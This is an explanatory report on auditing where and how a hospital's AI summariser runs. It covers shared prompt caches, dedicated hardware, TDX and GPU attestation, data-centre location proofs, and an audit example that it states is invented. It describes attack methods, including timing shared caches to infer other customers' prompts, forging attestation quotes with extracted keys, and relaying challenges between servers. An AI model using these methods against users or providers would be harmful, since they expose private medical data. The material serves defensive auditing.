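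If customers share this cache, a fast answer reveals that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such sharing at 17 providers in September and October 2024. Their method needs two accounts and no help from the provider:

1. The first account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times in case the provider's servers have separate caches.
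2. The second account sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and records how long the first token takes.
3. For comparison, an account also sends entirely new random prompts and times those.
4. After 250 timings of each kind, a statistical test checks whether the prompts with a repeated beginning were faster than chance would explain.

The chance that two prompts of random letters share even their first 15 tokens is below 1 in $10^{25}$, so a stranger's prompt is extremely unlikely to produce a hit by accident.

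The test compares two curves. If $F_{\text{repeated}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(t)$ are the shares of answers that had begun by time $t$, the test measures the largest gap between them,

$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\text{repeated}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\right].$$

Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they measured would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they used a stricter limit when they tested a provider several times. With 250 timings of each kind, the gap must be at least about 0.28, or 28 percentage points. For example, they would have reported caching if 60% of the repeated prompts but only 30% of the new ones had been answered within 300 milliseconds.

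The tests detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), customers in unrelated organisations shared the cache for at least one model. At OpenAI and Azure, this was a model that turns text into numbers for search. Users of OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within their own organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

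Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

DeepSeek had a prompt cache and reported hit counts in every response, but the audit could not tell hits from misses by their timing. An auditor relying on timing alone would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek had no cache. The mistake would have been harmless here, because DeepSeek's own hit counts confirmed that it kept each user's cache separate.

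### How a middleman can undo the separation

Providers separate caches by account, so a company that sends all its customers' requests through one account puts those customers into a single cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this in November and December 2025 with OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers. With direct access, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept accounts separate. Through OpenRouter's default route, all three showed some sharing between OpenRouter customers. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider accounts to OpenRouter.

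At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the requests that could have hit another customer's cache did so. The timing test did not detect this, and Fahey found it only because OpenAI's responses include a count of cached tokens. Where a provider reports that count, an auditor should check it before running a timing test.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenRouter on a larger scale and found sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 models. Those 12 carried about a third of the traffic the study considered. In each test, customer A sends a long random prompt, customer B sends the same prompt, A sends it again, and B sends an unrelated one. If the cached-token counts for the four requests are $[0, h, h, 0]$, where $h$ is a positive number, B has read A's cache. If they are $[0, 0, h, 0]$, the cache worked for A but B didn't reach it.

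Without the third request, a zero for B could mean that the provider never saved the prompt. Even with it, B's request may have gone to a different server, so one clean result doesn't prove that the accounts are always separate. A hit shows only that some account using the same cache sent that text, without identifying the customer. It doesn't prove that the accounts share a GPU either, because some providers keep the cache on disk, where many servers could read it.

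Free text is fairly safe from a snooping customer for now, but forms with a few blanks are more exposed. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time and couldn't do it reliably, partly because testing a guess also adds it to the cache. Sun and colleagues later recovered eight consecutive pieces of a test prompt on one commercial route, but the prompt was artificial and contained only 16 bits of unknown information. *Governing the KV Cache* cites earlier experiments that used cache timing to fill in the blanks of structured prompts. They got the disease right 62% of the time, but symptom descriptions only 13.5% of the time.

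The seller of the summariser is a middleman of the same kind. It checks summaries with a Claude model from Bedrock's catalogue, and every hospital's requests go through the seller's AWS account, so the provider sees perhaps thirty hospitals as one customer. If the prompts have a standard layout, with the diagnosis near the top, a user at one hospital might be able to test guesses about a patient at another. The user would have to reproduce everything before the diagnosis exactly and see precise response times or token counts, which the seller could withhold.

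Providers separate customers' caches at different levels. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates them by organisation. Anthropic's own API separates them by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation, but on Bedrock and Google Cloud, Claude's caches are separated by organisation. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* gives a narrower boundary, saying that caches are "unique to your Google Cloud project". A seller that relies on separate projects could use the four-request test to find out whether those projects share a cache.

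If the seller bought directly from Anthropic and served 150 hospitals, the limit of 100 workspaces would prevent it from giving each hospital its own. The seller could instead insert a secret code for each hospital into the prompt, after the common instructions and before the patient's record. The instructions would still match for every hospital, so the seller would keep most of the savings, but a record would match only for the hospital that sent it. Sun and colleagues estimate that separating customers this way raises costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. The seller's software has to add the code, because a user who could choose the code could use another hospital's.

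The hospital's auditor can check the result with two test accounts and random text, so the test needs no patient data. If the first account sends one request for each timing, the audit uses about 3.75 million tokens, which would cost about $19 at an assumed price of $5 per million.

### Paying for separate hardware

Providers also sell several kinds of exclusivity, and some of them exclude less than their names suggest.

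| What the customer buys | What it keeps other customers out of | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated server | The server's processors, memory and GPUs | The building, the network and network disks |
| Whole GPU | That chip, for as long as the rental lasts | The rest of the server |
| GPU partition | The partition's processors and memory | The rest of the chip and the server |
| Reserved capacity | Nothing, unless the contract also promises separate hardware | Everything |
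| Separate prompt cache | Traces of the customer's prompts | All the hardware |

Reserved capacity is the easiest to misunderstand. It guarantees that a machine, or a certain rate of processing, will be available when the customer needs it, but it doesn't guarantee separate hardware. By default, an AWS capacity reservation is for machines on servers that other accounts also use, and separate hardware is a different setting. A managed endpoint with "provisioned" throughput likewise guarantees only a rate of processing. If the seller's contract describes the capacity only as "reserved", the auditor should assume that the hardware is shared.

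In December 2025, the cheapest dedicated server cost $323 a month at AWS and $444 at Azure, according to Shao and colleagues. That was more than ten times what the same small workload cost on a serverless platform. Neither price would cover a server with data-centre GPUs, so they are only a starting point for estimating what the summariser would cost.

The premium depends mostly on how much of the server the customer can fill. If the summariser needs one GPU and the provider dedicates only whole eight-GPU servers, the seller pays for seven idle GPUs and its hardware bill rises about eightfold, assuming the same price per GPU. If the summariser needs 20 GPUs, the seller rents three servers with 24 in total, and the bill rises by 20%. Ristenpart and colleagues noted in 2009 that, with good planning, the waste for each type of machine never exceeds one server.

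For the hospital, separate caches are a better first demand than a dedicated server. They add about 2% to the seller's costs for the checking model, and they stop a kind of leak that researchers have repeatedly found on commercial services. A dedicated server makes sense if the contract or a regulator requires one, or if the platform separates its customers only with containers. The seller should then ask for a Dedicated Host or its equivalent, because the auditor can check the host identifier every month.

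## Signed hardware reports and proof of the data centre

The cloud provider writes a dedicated server's host identifier, so an auditor who checks it every month still relies on the provider's word. Attestation offers stronger evidence because the hardware signs a report with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. It works on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the provider's software.

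Suppose the seller of the record-summarising service moves its model to a confidential virtual machine with a GPU on Google Cloud and tells the hospital that the machine is in Frankfurt.

### How an Intel processor reports on itself

Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines is TDX, short for Trust Domain Extensions. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* and Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describe how an outsider can check one:

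1. The auditor sends the virtual machine a challenge of 64 random bytes, which the machine passes to the processor.
2. The processor produces a report that contains the challenge and the machine's measurements, which are hashes of the software it started with.
3. A protected program on the same server confirms that the report came from that server and signs it. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
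4. The auditor follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to Intel and checks that Intel hasn't revoked any of them.
5. The auditor compares the challenge, the measurements and the version of the processor's security software with the expected values.

The challenge stops the seller from sending an old report, because nobody could have known the random bytes in advance.

The processor keeps most of the measurements in registers that software can add to but can't overwrite. If a register contains $R$ and the next piece of software has the hash $m$, the new value is

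$$R' = H(R \,\|\, m),$$

where $\|$ joins the two values end to end and $H$ is the hash function SHA-384. Changing a single byte of any piece, or loading the pieces in a different order, changes the final value, and there is no practical way to steer the register back to the expected one.

The standard measurements might not cover the model's weights, so a valid report could describe a program that loads whatever weights it finds on the disk. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, customers can add their own measurements to one of the registers. The seller's program could record a hash of the weights there before loading them.

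A hash is useful only if the auditor knows what it should be. Google publishes signed reference values for its firmware, and its free tool compares them with the report. For the seller's own software, the auditor has to build the program from its source code and compare the hashes, or rely on a reviewer who has done so. If the seller keeps the code secret, the auditor can still confirm that the same software started in January and in June, but can't check what that software does.

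The auditor also has to make sure that patients' records go to the machine that produced the report. The virtual machine can create an encryption key in its protected memory and put the public half in the report. If the hospital encrypts each record with that key, a server elsewhere could not read it, which stops the simple relays that defeat tests of a model's outputs. In June 2026, Google released open-source software that encrypts AI prompts this way (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). The program on the attested machine could still forward a record after decrypting it, which is another reason to read its code.

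A model's owner can use attestation in a similar way to protect the weights. The owner gives the platform an encrypted copy and releases the key only to a machine whose report passes the checks.

### Adding the accelerator's report

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, which needs its own report. NVIDIA built the necessary hardware into its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. As it starts, the GPU measures its own firmware and signs the results.

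If the seller sends the auditor a valid processor report and a valid GPU report, the two could come from different servers. Software inside the virtual machine links them. On Google Cloud, NVIDIA's official driver opens a secure session with the GPU, and a program then sends the GPU a challenge and checks its report. The processor's report covers the software that started, so the auditor can confirm that the machine loaded a genuine driver and the right checking program. To leave a permanent record, the seller could have that program include a hash of the GPU's report in the data that the processor signs.

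A GPU can fail a check even if no one has tampered with it. Google Cloud warns of a known fault in which one of the GPU's measurements doesn't match. Stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again works around the problem, but rebooting it from inside does not. The machine may restart on a different server, so the auditor should also request a new processor report.

A large model may need several GPUs. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the chips that work with its design for confidential containers, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds the newer Rubin generation.

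| Hardware | One GPU in a confidential machine | Several GPUs in a confidential machine |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Yes | Yes, in a mode called Protected PCIe |
| B200 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes | Not listed |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Not listed separately | A whole rack |

Protected PCIe puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one confidential virtual machine, and the auditor can check reports from both the GPUs and the switches. NVIDIA left the links between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. Other customers' software can't reach those links, but the mode presumably protects less against someone who can open the server.

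NVIDIA's container design also requires the provider to assign all the GPUs on a server to one confidential virtual machine, so a provider that follows this rule can't give another customer any of that server's GPUs. The auditor would need the provider to confirm that it follows the rule, because a GPU's report doesn't list the server's other users.

Google Cloud offers confidential computing on H100s through Confidential Space, a service that lets several organisations combine data without showing it to each other or to Google. In June 2026 it also began previewing confidential G4 machines, which use the RTX PRO 6000, in every region that has ordinary G4 machines. Lugani and Narjala describe the G4's processor protection as AMD SEV. Google Cloud's attestation guide describes reports signed by AMD's hardware only for a newer version, SEV-SNP. A plain SEV machine relies on a report from software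 that Google manages. However, one customer quoted in the announcement mentions hardware-signed reports for both the processor and the GPU, so the auditor should check whose certificate is on the processor's report.

How much the hospital gains also depends on who controls the software. NVIDIA describes an arrangement where the customer rents a dedicated server and runs everything on it. This doesn't require trusting the data centre's owner, but it does require trusting the customer's own administrators. If the seller were that customer, the arrangement would protect it from the cloud provider but wouldn't protect the hospital from the seller.

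### What valid reports leave open

Even if every signature and hash is correct, the reports answer only some of the hospital's questions.

| Question | What valid reports establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model run? | An identifier for the processor | The country, the building and the server's owner |
| On what does it run? | A genuine processor and GPU, and the versions of their firmware | Any other machines that also serve the model |
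| With whom does it share the server? | That the processor isolates the virtual machine's memory | Whether there are other customers, and who they are |
| Which software runs? | The software measured at the start | Unmeasured weights, and changes after the start |
| Who operates it? | Nothing directly, though the code may reveal who can log in | The people and companies with physical access |

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that each processor has its own Platform Provisioning ID, which every confidential virtual machine on it can obtain. An auditor who records this ID each month can tell whether the model is still on the same processor, though not where that processor is. This takes far less work than timing the GPU's memory. The operator can reset the ID, so a change doesn't prove that the seller moved the model.

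The measurements describe how the machine started, so the hashes can stay the same if an attacker later breaks into the summariser through a flaw. The isolation has also had flaws. Rezabek and colleagues cite several attacks in which the software beneath a confidential virtual machine inferred secrets from how the virtual machine ran. The quote includes a security version, and an auditor should therefore insist that it is up to date.

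### Why the building matters

A signed report's guarantees depend on where the server is, because they don't cover every physical attack. Memory encryption protects against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them later, but it isn't designed to withstand someone who tampers with the hardware while the server is running. Rezabek and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated such attacks with equipment costing less than $1,000.

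In an attack disclosed in October 2025, researchers used an extracted signing key to produce a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements. The quote passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Once an attacker has extracted a signing key, a valid signature no longer shows that the processor is protecting anything.

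Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to defend against active physical tampering. This is accurate, and keeping strangers away from the servers is normally the data centre's job. But the hospital can trust the report only if the server is in a well-guarded building, which it can't check because the report doesn't identify the building.

A cloud customer can't normally touch the servers it rents, but a dishonest seller could buy its own TDX server, extract the key, and send the hospital reports for software that was never running. The certificate would still contain the ID of that server's processor, because Intel issues the certificate and the seller can't alter it. The auditor could therefore detect the forged reports if it had a reliable way to tell which processors belong to Google. Several recent schemes are meant to provide one.

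### Tying the processor to the provider's security chip

Rezabek and colleagues' scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses a second security chip found in many servers, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM records measurements as the server starts and signs them. If the cloud provider has certified the TPM's key, a signature made with that key shows that the server belongs to that provider.

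An operator could still combine reports from two servers by running the confidential virtual machine on its own hardware and forwarding the auditor's TPM challenge to an honest server in the cloud. Both reports would be genuine, but the model would be running in the wrong place. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack.

Their strongest defence is for **bare-metal servers**, where a customer rents the whole physical machine and installs the software beneath the virtual machines. That software includes a virtual TPM, a program that gives a virtual machine its own version of the chip. The binding has five steps:

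1. As the server starts, the physical TPM records its firmware and operating system. An Intel feature called TXT then measures the software that runs the virtual machines, including the virtual TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved list. If someone changes the software, the key becomes unusable.
3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key. This connects that key to the provider's certificate.
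4. The confidential virtual machine puts the same hash into the report that the Intel processor signs.
5. The auditor checks that both reports are fresh, that their signatures are valid, that the hashes are the same and that the measurements agree.

The provider and Intel have then each vouched for the same key through separate chains of certificates.

In the **managed version**, the provider runs the virtual TPM and all the software around it. The auditor compares the start-up measurements in the virtual TPM's report with those in the processor's report. Rezabek and colleagues describe the provider's software as hostile in one part of their paper and as trusted in another. They acknowledge that the link is weaker here and depends on the provider's integrity, so an auditor should assume that using the managed version means trusting that software.

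Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that if the auditor accepts the combined evidence, the confidential virtual machine and the virtual TPM ran on the same physical server. They call this property location binding. The proof covers attackers who control the server's software but can't touch its hardware.

The result also depends on which software the auditor approves. Rezabek and colleagues point out that two servers with identical software produce identical measurements, so a match alone doesn't prove there is only one server. The hashes would also agree if someone copied the hash of a distant server's key into a local report. The approved software therefore has to reject requests to sign on behalf of a virtual machine on another server, and someone has to read its code to confirm that it does.

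### The prototype and its cost

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only provider in their survey that fully supported both versions. Azure offered TDX virtual machines with virtual TPMs, but Microsoft adds a software layer that can prevent the two sets of measurements from matching. AWS did not offer TDX. AMD's processors lack the registers that record software loaded after startup, so the method doesn't yet work on machines that use them, including Google's confidential G4 machines.

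They repeated each operation 500 times and report these approximate averages:

| Operation | Managed virtual machine | Bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM report | 0.3 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| TDX report | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparing the measurements | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The managed figures add up to 0.55 seconds, which the paper rounds to about 0.6. It gives no total for the bare-metal version, whose figures add up to about 1.85 seconds, or 1.3 if the server produces both reports at once. These are rough estimates, because Rezabek and colleagues timed the parts separately and on different machines. Either delay would be negligible for a check once a day or at the start of each session.

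The virtual TPM's certificate often names the cloud region and zone. Rezabek and colleagues treat this as a privacy problem, since a company may not want its customers to know where it operates. They suggest having the virtual machine compare the reports itself and release only a yes or no. Another option is a cryptographic proof that the certificate belongs to one of several approved providers, without revealing which. Neither option would suit the hospital, because it wants to know the region. It should ask for the certificate itself.

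They also propose a public register of virtual TPM keys, mainly to catch cloned virtual machines that share a key. For a server promised to one confidential virtual machine, the register should list only one virtual key for the physical TPM. A second key would suggest that another virtual machine is running on the server, although the register wouldn't reveal an ordinary virtual machine without a registered key.

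### Can the hospital trust the provider's certificate?

Data Center Execution Assurance assumes that the provider doesn't tamper with its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain from tampering. This argument is persuasive when Google hosts a hospital's summariser.

This argument is less persuasive in other cases. A technician who takes a bribe doesn't bear the company's losses. A government can order a provider to cooperate and keep quiet about it. A small hosting company has less reputation to lose, and the weights of a leading AI model may be worth more than the whole company. In a leased building, the landlord's staff may have access too.

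The scheme can't detect lapses in physical security or disposal. A provider could certify a TPM in an unguarded warehouse, and the auditor would see the same valid certificate as for one in a data centre. The provider also has to erase the keys when it retires a server, or a buyer could take the server home with its certificate intact. The hospital still needs audit reports on physical security for evidence about guards, doors and disposal.

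The scheme reduces the number of companies the hospital has to trust. A small seller could otherwise be running the model on any server it liked. The scheme lets the hospital confirm that the server belongs to a named provider, and then decide whether it trusts that provider.

In a follow-up, Rezabek et al. (2026) point out that Azure and Google already supply part of this evidence. Microsoft's attestation service issues signed tokens, and Google signs the certificates of its virtual TPMs. They consider this enough for a customer who has a contract with the provider. The hospital's contract is with the seller, so the hospital might have little recourse if Google's certificate were wrong.

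### Public lists of machines

Google now offers a simpler check through a public registry of the servers that host its TDX machines, indexed by Platform Provisioning ID. The auditor extracts the ID from the certificate in the quote and looks it up. The entry contains the server's location and the date Google last renewed its attestation certificates.

In Google's example, the virtual machine is in the zone us-central1-c, but the registry entry gives only the region, us-central1. For Frankfurt, the region would be europe-west3. If the seller's quote led to an entry for Virginia, the hospital would have strong evidence against the Frankfurt claim. An entry for Frankfurt would support the claim, but only as far as the hospital trusts Google's records. The date doesn't show where the server is today, because Google may have last renewed the certificates months earlier.

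Google also ties the quote to one virtual machine. It hashes the customer's project number, the zone and the machine's ID, and puts the result in a field of the TDX report. Google's tool reads the three values from inside the machine and recalculates the hash. An outside auditor could do the same calculation if the seller supplied the values. This would prevent the seller from passing off a report from another Google customer's machine as its own.

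Flashbots runs services for the Ethereum blockchain and employs several of the researchers behind Data Center Execution Assurance. It has added the registry lookup to its checking software but would prefer Intel's **Platform Ownership Endorsements**, because any hosting company could use them.

A platform ownership endorsement is a signed statement that a processor with a certain ID belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026), a draft standard, sets out the format. The owner, or a company acting for it, signs the statement, while Intel only defines the format. The auditor checks that the ID in the statement matches the one in the quote, but needs another way to verify the signer's identity.

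The endorsement names a server's owner but not its location, so it could show that a server belongs to Google but not that it is in Frankfurt. It can also become outdated, because Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default and the draft includes no way to cancel a single one. If a company sells a server after two years, the old endorsement could name the wrong owner for three more. Bronk and colleagues recommend that the seller reset the processor, which gives it a new ID that the old endorsement doesn't match.

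Endorsements are still new. In the post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel writes that the first version of Intel's generator supports extracting the processors' IDs, one of the steps needed to create an endorsement.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a registry that doesn't depend on a single provider. Most of the members listed in iExec's *Proof of Cloud* are blockchain companies, including Flashbots. Their software often runs on servers owned by strangers, so they have more reason than most to worry about physical attacks. zkVerify (2025), one of the members, reports that at the alliance's first registration session, members sent random challenges to five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, checked the TDX quotes and compared results. They did this from a conference, so presumably none of them was near the machines.

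| | Who vouches for the machine | What it adds to the processor's report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The provider, through a certified TPM | The provider's name, often the region, and on bare metal the state of the server's software | A prototype that needs particular hardware |
| Google's host registry | Google | That the server is Google's, with its region or zone | Covers only Google |
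| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner or a company acting for it | The owner's name | No way to cancel one before it expires |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance's registry | A group of member companies | That members have checked the machine | Very few machines in its first session |

Google's registry is the obvious choice for the seller's machine in Frankfurt because it is available now, takes almost no effort to check and includes the location. It doesn't cover the state of the software beneath the virtual machine, but the bare-metal version of Data Center Execution Assurance does. Rezabek and colleagues suggest combining their scheme with Intel's endorsements because an honest owner's server can still run altered software.

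### AI services that outsiders can check

The most ambitious service of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. In June 2026, Apple extended it to another company's data centres for the first time, using servers on Google Cloud. These servers combine Intel TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip (InfoQ, *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, 2026).

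In Apple's design, the user's device confirms that the server is running software Apple has published before sending a request, and encrypts the request so that only such a server can read it. Few users could judge whether the software is safe, so Apple lets outside researchers examine it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the promises they can test, including that the servers keep no user data after answering and that administrators have no special access to running servers.

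According to Lugani and Narjala, the software beneath the virtual machines is also open source. A TDX report covers the virtual machine but not this software, which cloud customers normally can't see. Researchers can examine the published code, but customers still have to rely on Google to keep intruders away from the servers.

Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. NCC Group, a security company, has audited it, and Google publishes hashes of the software, according to eWeek's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI*. But Google runs both the service and the data centres. With Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, Apple is responsible for the service and Google for the buildings, so either company would find it harder to secretly change the service alone.

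Google also offers its Gemini models, in preview, on NVIDIA hardware in customers' own data centres. NVIDIA says the operators of those data centres can't see or alter the protected data. That is plausible for an operator who controls only the software, but these operators also have physical access to the servers and could attempt the kind of tampering that Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against. Google therefore has to trust the customer's physical security, just as cloud customers normally have to trust Google's.

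The hospital can't run the seller's model on Apple's service, but the seller could copy Apple's approach by publishing its program or showing it to a reviewer the hospital trusts. The hospital's software then wouldn't send a record until the server had passed the checks. The hospital needn't write those checks itself. Intel Trust Authority is a free service that, according to Intel, verifies reports independently of the cloud provider. It has been generally available for Google's Confidential Space since June 2026. Intel also makes the TDX processors, so a hospital worried about a flaw in Intel's own keys would gain little from the service.

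The seller might instead offer a web page stating that its server has passed attestation. The hospital would then have to trust the seller's word, because it would have no signed report to check. To get independent evidence, the hospital or its auditor has to choose the challenge, receive the signed reports and compare the hashes.

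## A worked audit of one model in two deployments

The audit below is invented, including the seller, the hospital and all the measurements, but the cloud services, their limits and the published detection rates are real.

The seller now runs one copy of its record summariser on a machine rented from Google Cloud and another behind a managed endpoint, Amazon Bedrock's service for imported models. The same contract clause covers both copies. From 1 January to 30 June, the summariser may process the hospital's records only in EU member states, only on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and only with the weights the hospital approved in December.

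The hospital's auditor gives each part of the clause one of four verdicts:

- *Established* means that the claim could be false only if someone had defeated hardware or physics that the auditor has reason to trust.
- *Supported* means that the evidence would probably look different if the claim were false, although an interested party supplied some of it.
- *Only promised* means that an accountable company has stated the claim and the auditor has nothing else.
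- *Unknown* means that nobody in a position to know has even stated it.

The auditor runs the quickest checks first, because a wrong setting can end the audit within an hour. These checks also supply the claimed location needed to judge a network delay later, and the expected value needed to judge a hash.

### The rented machine

Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with an H100 in three zones, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*. It has no confidential GPU machines in Frankfurt, so the seller puts this copy in the Dutch zone, europe-west4-c. The auditor makes six checks:

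1. **Documents.** The latest SOC 2 report covers the Dutch site and this type of machine, but only up to 31 March.
2. **Settings.** The account's history shows one machine running the model, in europe-west4-c. Three engineers can create machines, and no rule stops them from choosing a US zone.
3. **Signed reports.** The processor and the GPU both answer a fresh challenge. The hashes of the program and weights match those that an independent reviewer calculated, and Google's public registry lists the processor in the Dutch region.
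4. **Delay.** The auditor sends the machine a secret, encrypted so that only the attested machine can read it. A landmark in Groningen then times replies that only a machine with the secret can give. The fastest takes 1.1 milliseconds.
5. **Answers.** Each month the seller reruns 400 randomly chosen requests on another H100 and compares the results.
6. **Counts.** The attested machine decrypted as many records as the hospital sent it.

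A reply in 1.1 milliseconds puts the machine within 165 km of Groningen, even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) allows a margin of at least 50 km before rejecting a claimed location, and up to 300 km for a site inferred from public records. The auditor knows exactly where the landmark is, so 50 km is enough here. Adding it extends the limit to 215 km, and the nearest land outside the EU, in England, is well beyond that at about 330 km.

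The auditor can also use the secret to tell whether the machine has moved between checks. Google Cloud can't move a GPU machine while it is running, so it has to stop the machine for host maintenance, according to its *Handling GPU host maintenance events*. The program keeps the secret only in encrypted memory, so stopping the machine erases the secret. As long as the machine keeps answering correctly, it is still on the same server. The answers stopped once, for 95 minutes on 14 May, and the auditor repeated the third and fourth checks before the hospital sent any more records.

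For the fifth check, the seller has to record how many requests the GPU was handling together. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some groups of batch sizes give identical results while a model is writing, but that these groups become rarer as the text gets longer. If the chip, software and batch size are the same, a mismatch in the results needs an explanation.

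The auditor has to trust Intel and NVIDIA for the signatures, and Google for its statement about moving machines and for the guards at its data centre, since Rezabek and colleagues explain that a signed report doesn't rule out physical tampering. The auditor also relies on the reviewer who read the seller's program, because a program that passed the secret or the records to another machine would defeat the test. On those terms, the auditor can sign this:

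> From 1 January to 30 June, the machine that decrypted the hospital's records was in the EU, had an NVIDIA H100 and had started with the approved program and weights. This excludes 95 minutes on 14 May, when the machine was stopped.

### The managed endpoint

The second copy is in Bedrock's Frankfurt region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import is now available* (2025) advertises that customers can use imported models "without having to manage the underlying instances". That leaves the auditor with no machine to time or question, so the order of checks is shorter:

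1. **Documents.** AWS's audit report covers Bedrock in Frankfurt.
2. **Settings.** The model's identifier contains the Frankfurt region, and its creation date is in December. AWS also offers model import in US regions, so the auditor asks for the list of imported models there too. It is empty.
3. **Logs and counts.** The seller's application sent 240,000 requests in six months, and CloudTrail has 240,000 entries, all in Frankfurt.
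4. **Answers.** Each month the seller scores 200 randomly chosen answers against its own copy of the model, using the API-TAIL method.
5. **Written questions.** The seller asks AWS which accelerator and number format it uses. Suppose AWS doesn't name either.

The auditor could try to identify the chip from the model's answers. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, a classifier distinguished an H100, an A100 and an L4 every time when random word choice was off. It needed as few as 113 prompts to identify all the parts of the system it covered. With random word choice on, its average accuracy for the GPU fell to between 58% and 78%. The seller can switch random word choice off, but it can't build the reference copy of Bedrock's serving system that the method needs. In this audit the classifier's output is H100, but it can identify only NVIDIA chips and Bedrock might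 use Amazon's Trainium, so the auditor leaves the verdict as unknown.

The monthly scores are better evidence. If API-TAIL has a 69% chance of detecting that a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, six independent audits would all miss it only about once in 1,100 cases. If the substitute is a previous version of the same model, the chance of detection can be as low as 33% on short answers, and at that rate all six audits would miss it 9% of the time. Because 8-bit compression counts as legitimate under this method, the scores can't show whether AWS compressed the weights.

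For this copy, the auditor has to trust AWS on location and on everything beneath the endpoint, and the seller for a complete set of logs. The strongest sentence is weaker:

AWS's records place all 240,000 logged requests in Frankfurt. Six monthly samples showed no sign that a noticeably different model wrote a tenth or more of the answers.

| Claim | Rented machine | Managed endpoint |
|---|---|---|
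| The copy serving the hospital is in the EU | Established | Supported, by settings and logs |
| None of the hospital's requests runs elsewhere | Established, for records encrypted to the attested machine | Only promised, by AWS |
| The chip is an H100 | Established | Unknown |
| No other model writes the answers | Established when the machine starts, supported afterwards | Supported, for shares of 10% or more |
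| The weights are uncompressed | Established when the machine starts, supported afterwards | Unknown |
| No other customer shares the server | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row isn't in the contract, but the hospital had asked about it. The seller can't fix it for the rented machine by paying for a dedicated server, because Google Cloud doesn't allow virtual machines with Intel TDX on its dedicated servers.

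### How many answers to check

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling a provider's controls. If a share $p$ of requests goes wrong, setting $(1-p)^n$ to 5% gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The rates in the table are those that Anthropic published for its misrouted Claude requests in 2025.

| Share of requests affected | Checks needed | Checks needed if each recognises only half the bad answers |
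|---|---|---|
| 16% | 18 | 36 |
| 0.8% | 373 | 748 |
| 0.18% | 1,663 | 3,328 |
| 0.0004% | About 749,000 | About 1.5 million |

This is why the seller reruns 400 answers a month on the rented machine, which gives it a 96% chance each month of catching a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Over six months, the 2,400 reruns would catch a lasting fault that affects 0.18% of requests about 99% of the time. The rarest fault is impractical to catch because it would take 749,000 checks. The managed endpoint handles 40,000 requests a month, so this would take nearly 19 months even if the seller checked every answer. Six months of traffic would contain about one bad answer.

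The middle column assumes a perfect check, which recognises every bad answer and never flags a good one. An exact rerun comes close, but scoring text doesn't. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prove a version of the formula for imperfect checks. If a service sends a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to another model, and the check flags a share $q$ of that model's answers, then

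$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

requests are enough, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. With $\delta$ at 5%, $\varepsilon$ at 0.8% and $q$ at one half, this gives 749, almost the same as the table.

The formula assumes that one flagged answer is enough to raise an alarm, so the check must very rarely flag honest answers. If it wrongly flagged one honest answer in 1,000, then 748 checks would produce a false alarm in about 53% of honest audits. Requiring several flags avoids this but takes more requests. When the two models' answers are hard to tell apart, the number of requests needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the affected share $\varepsilon$ quadruples that number.

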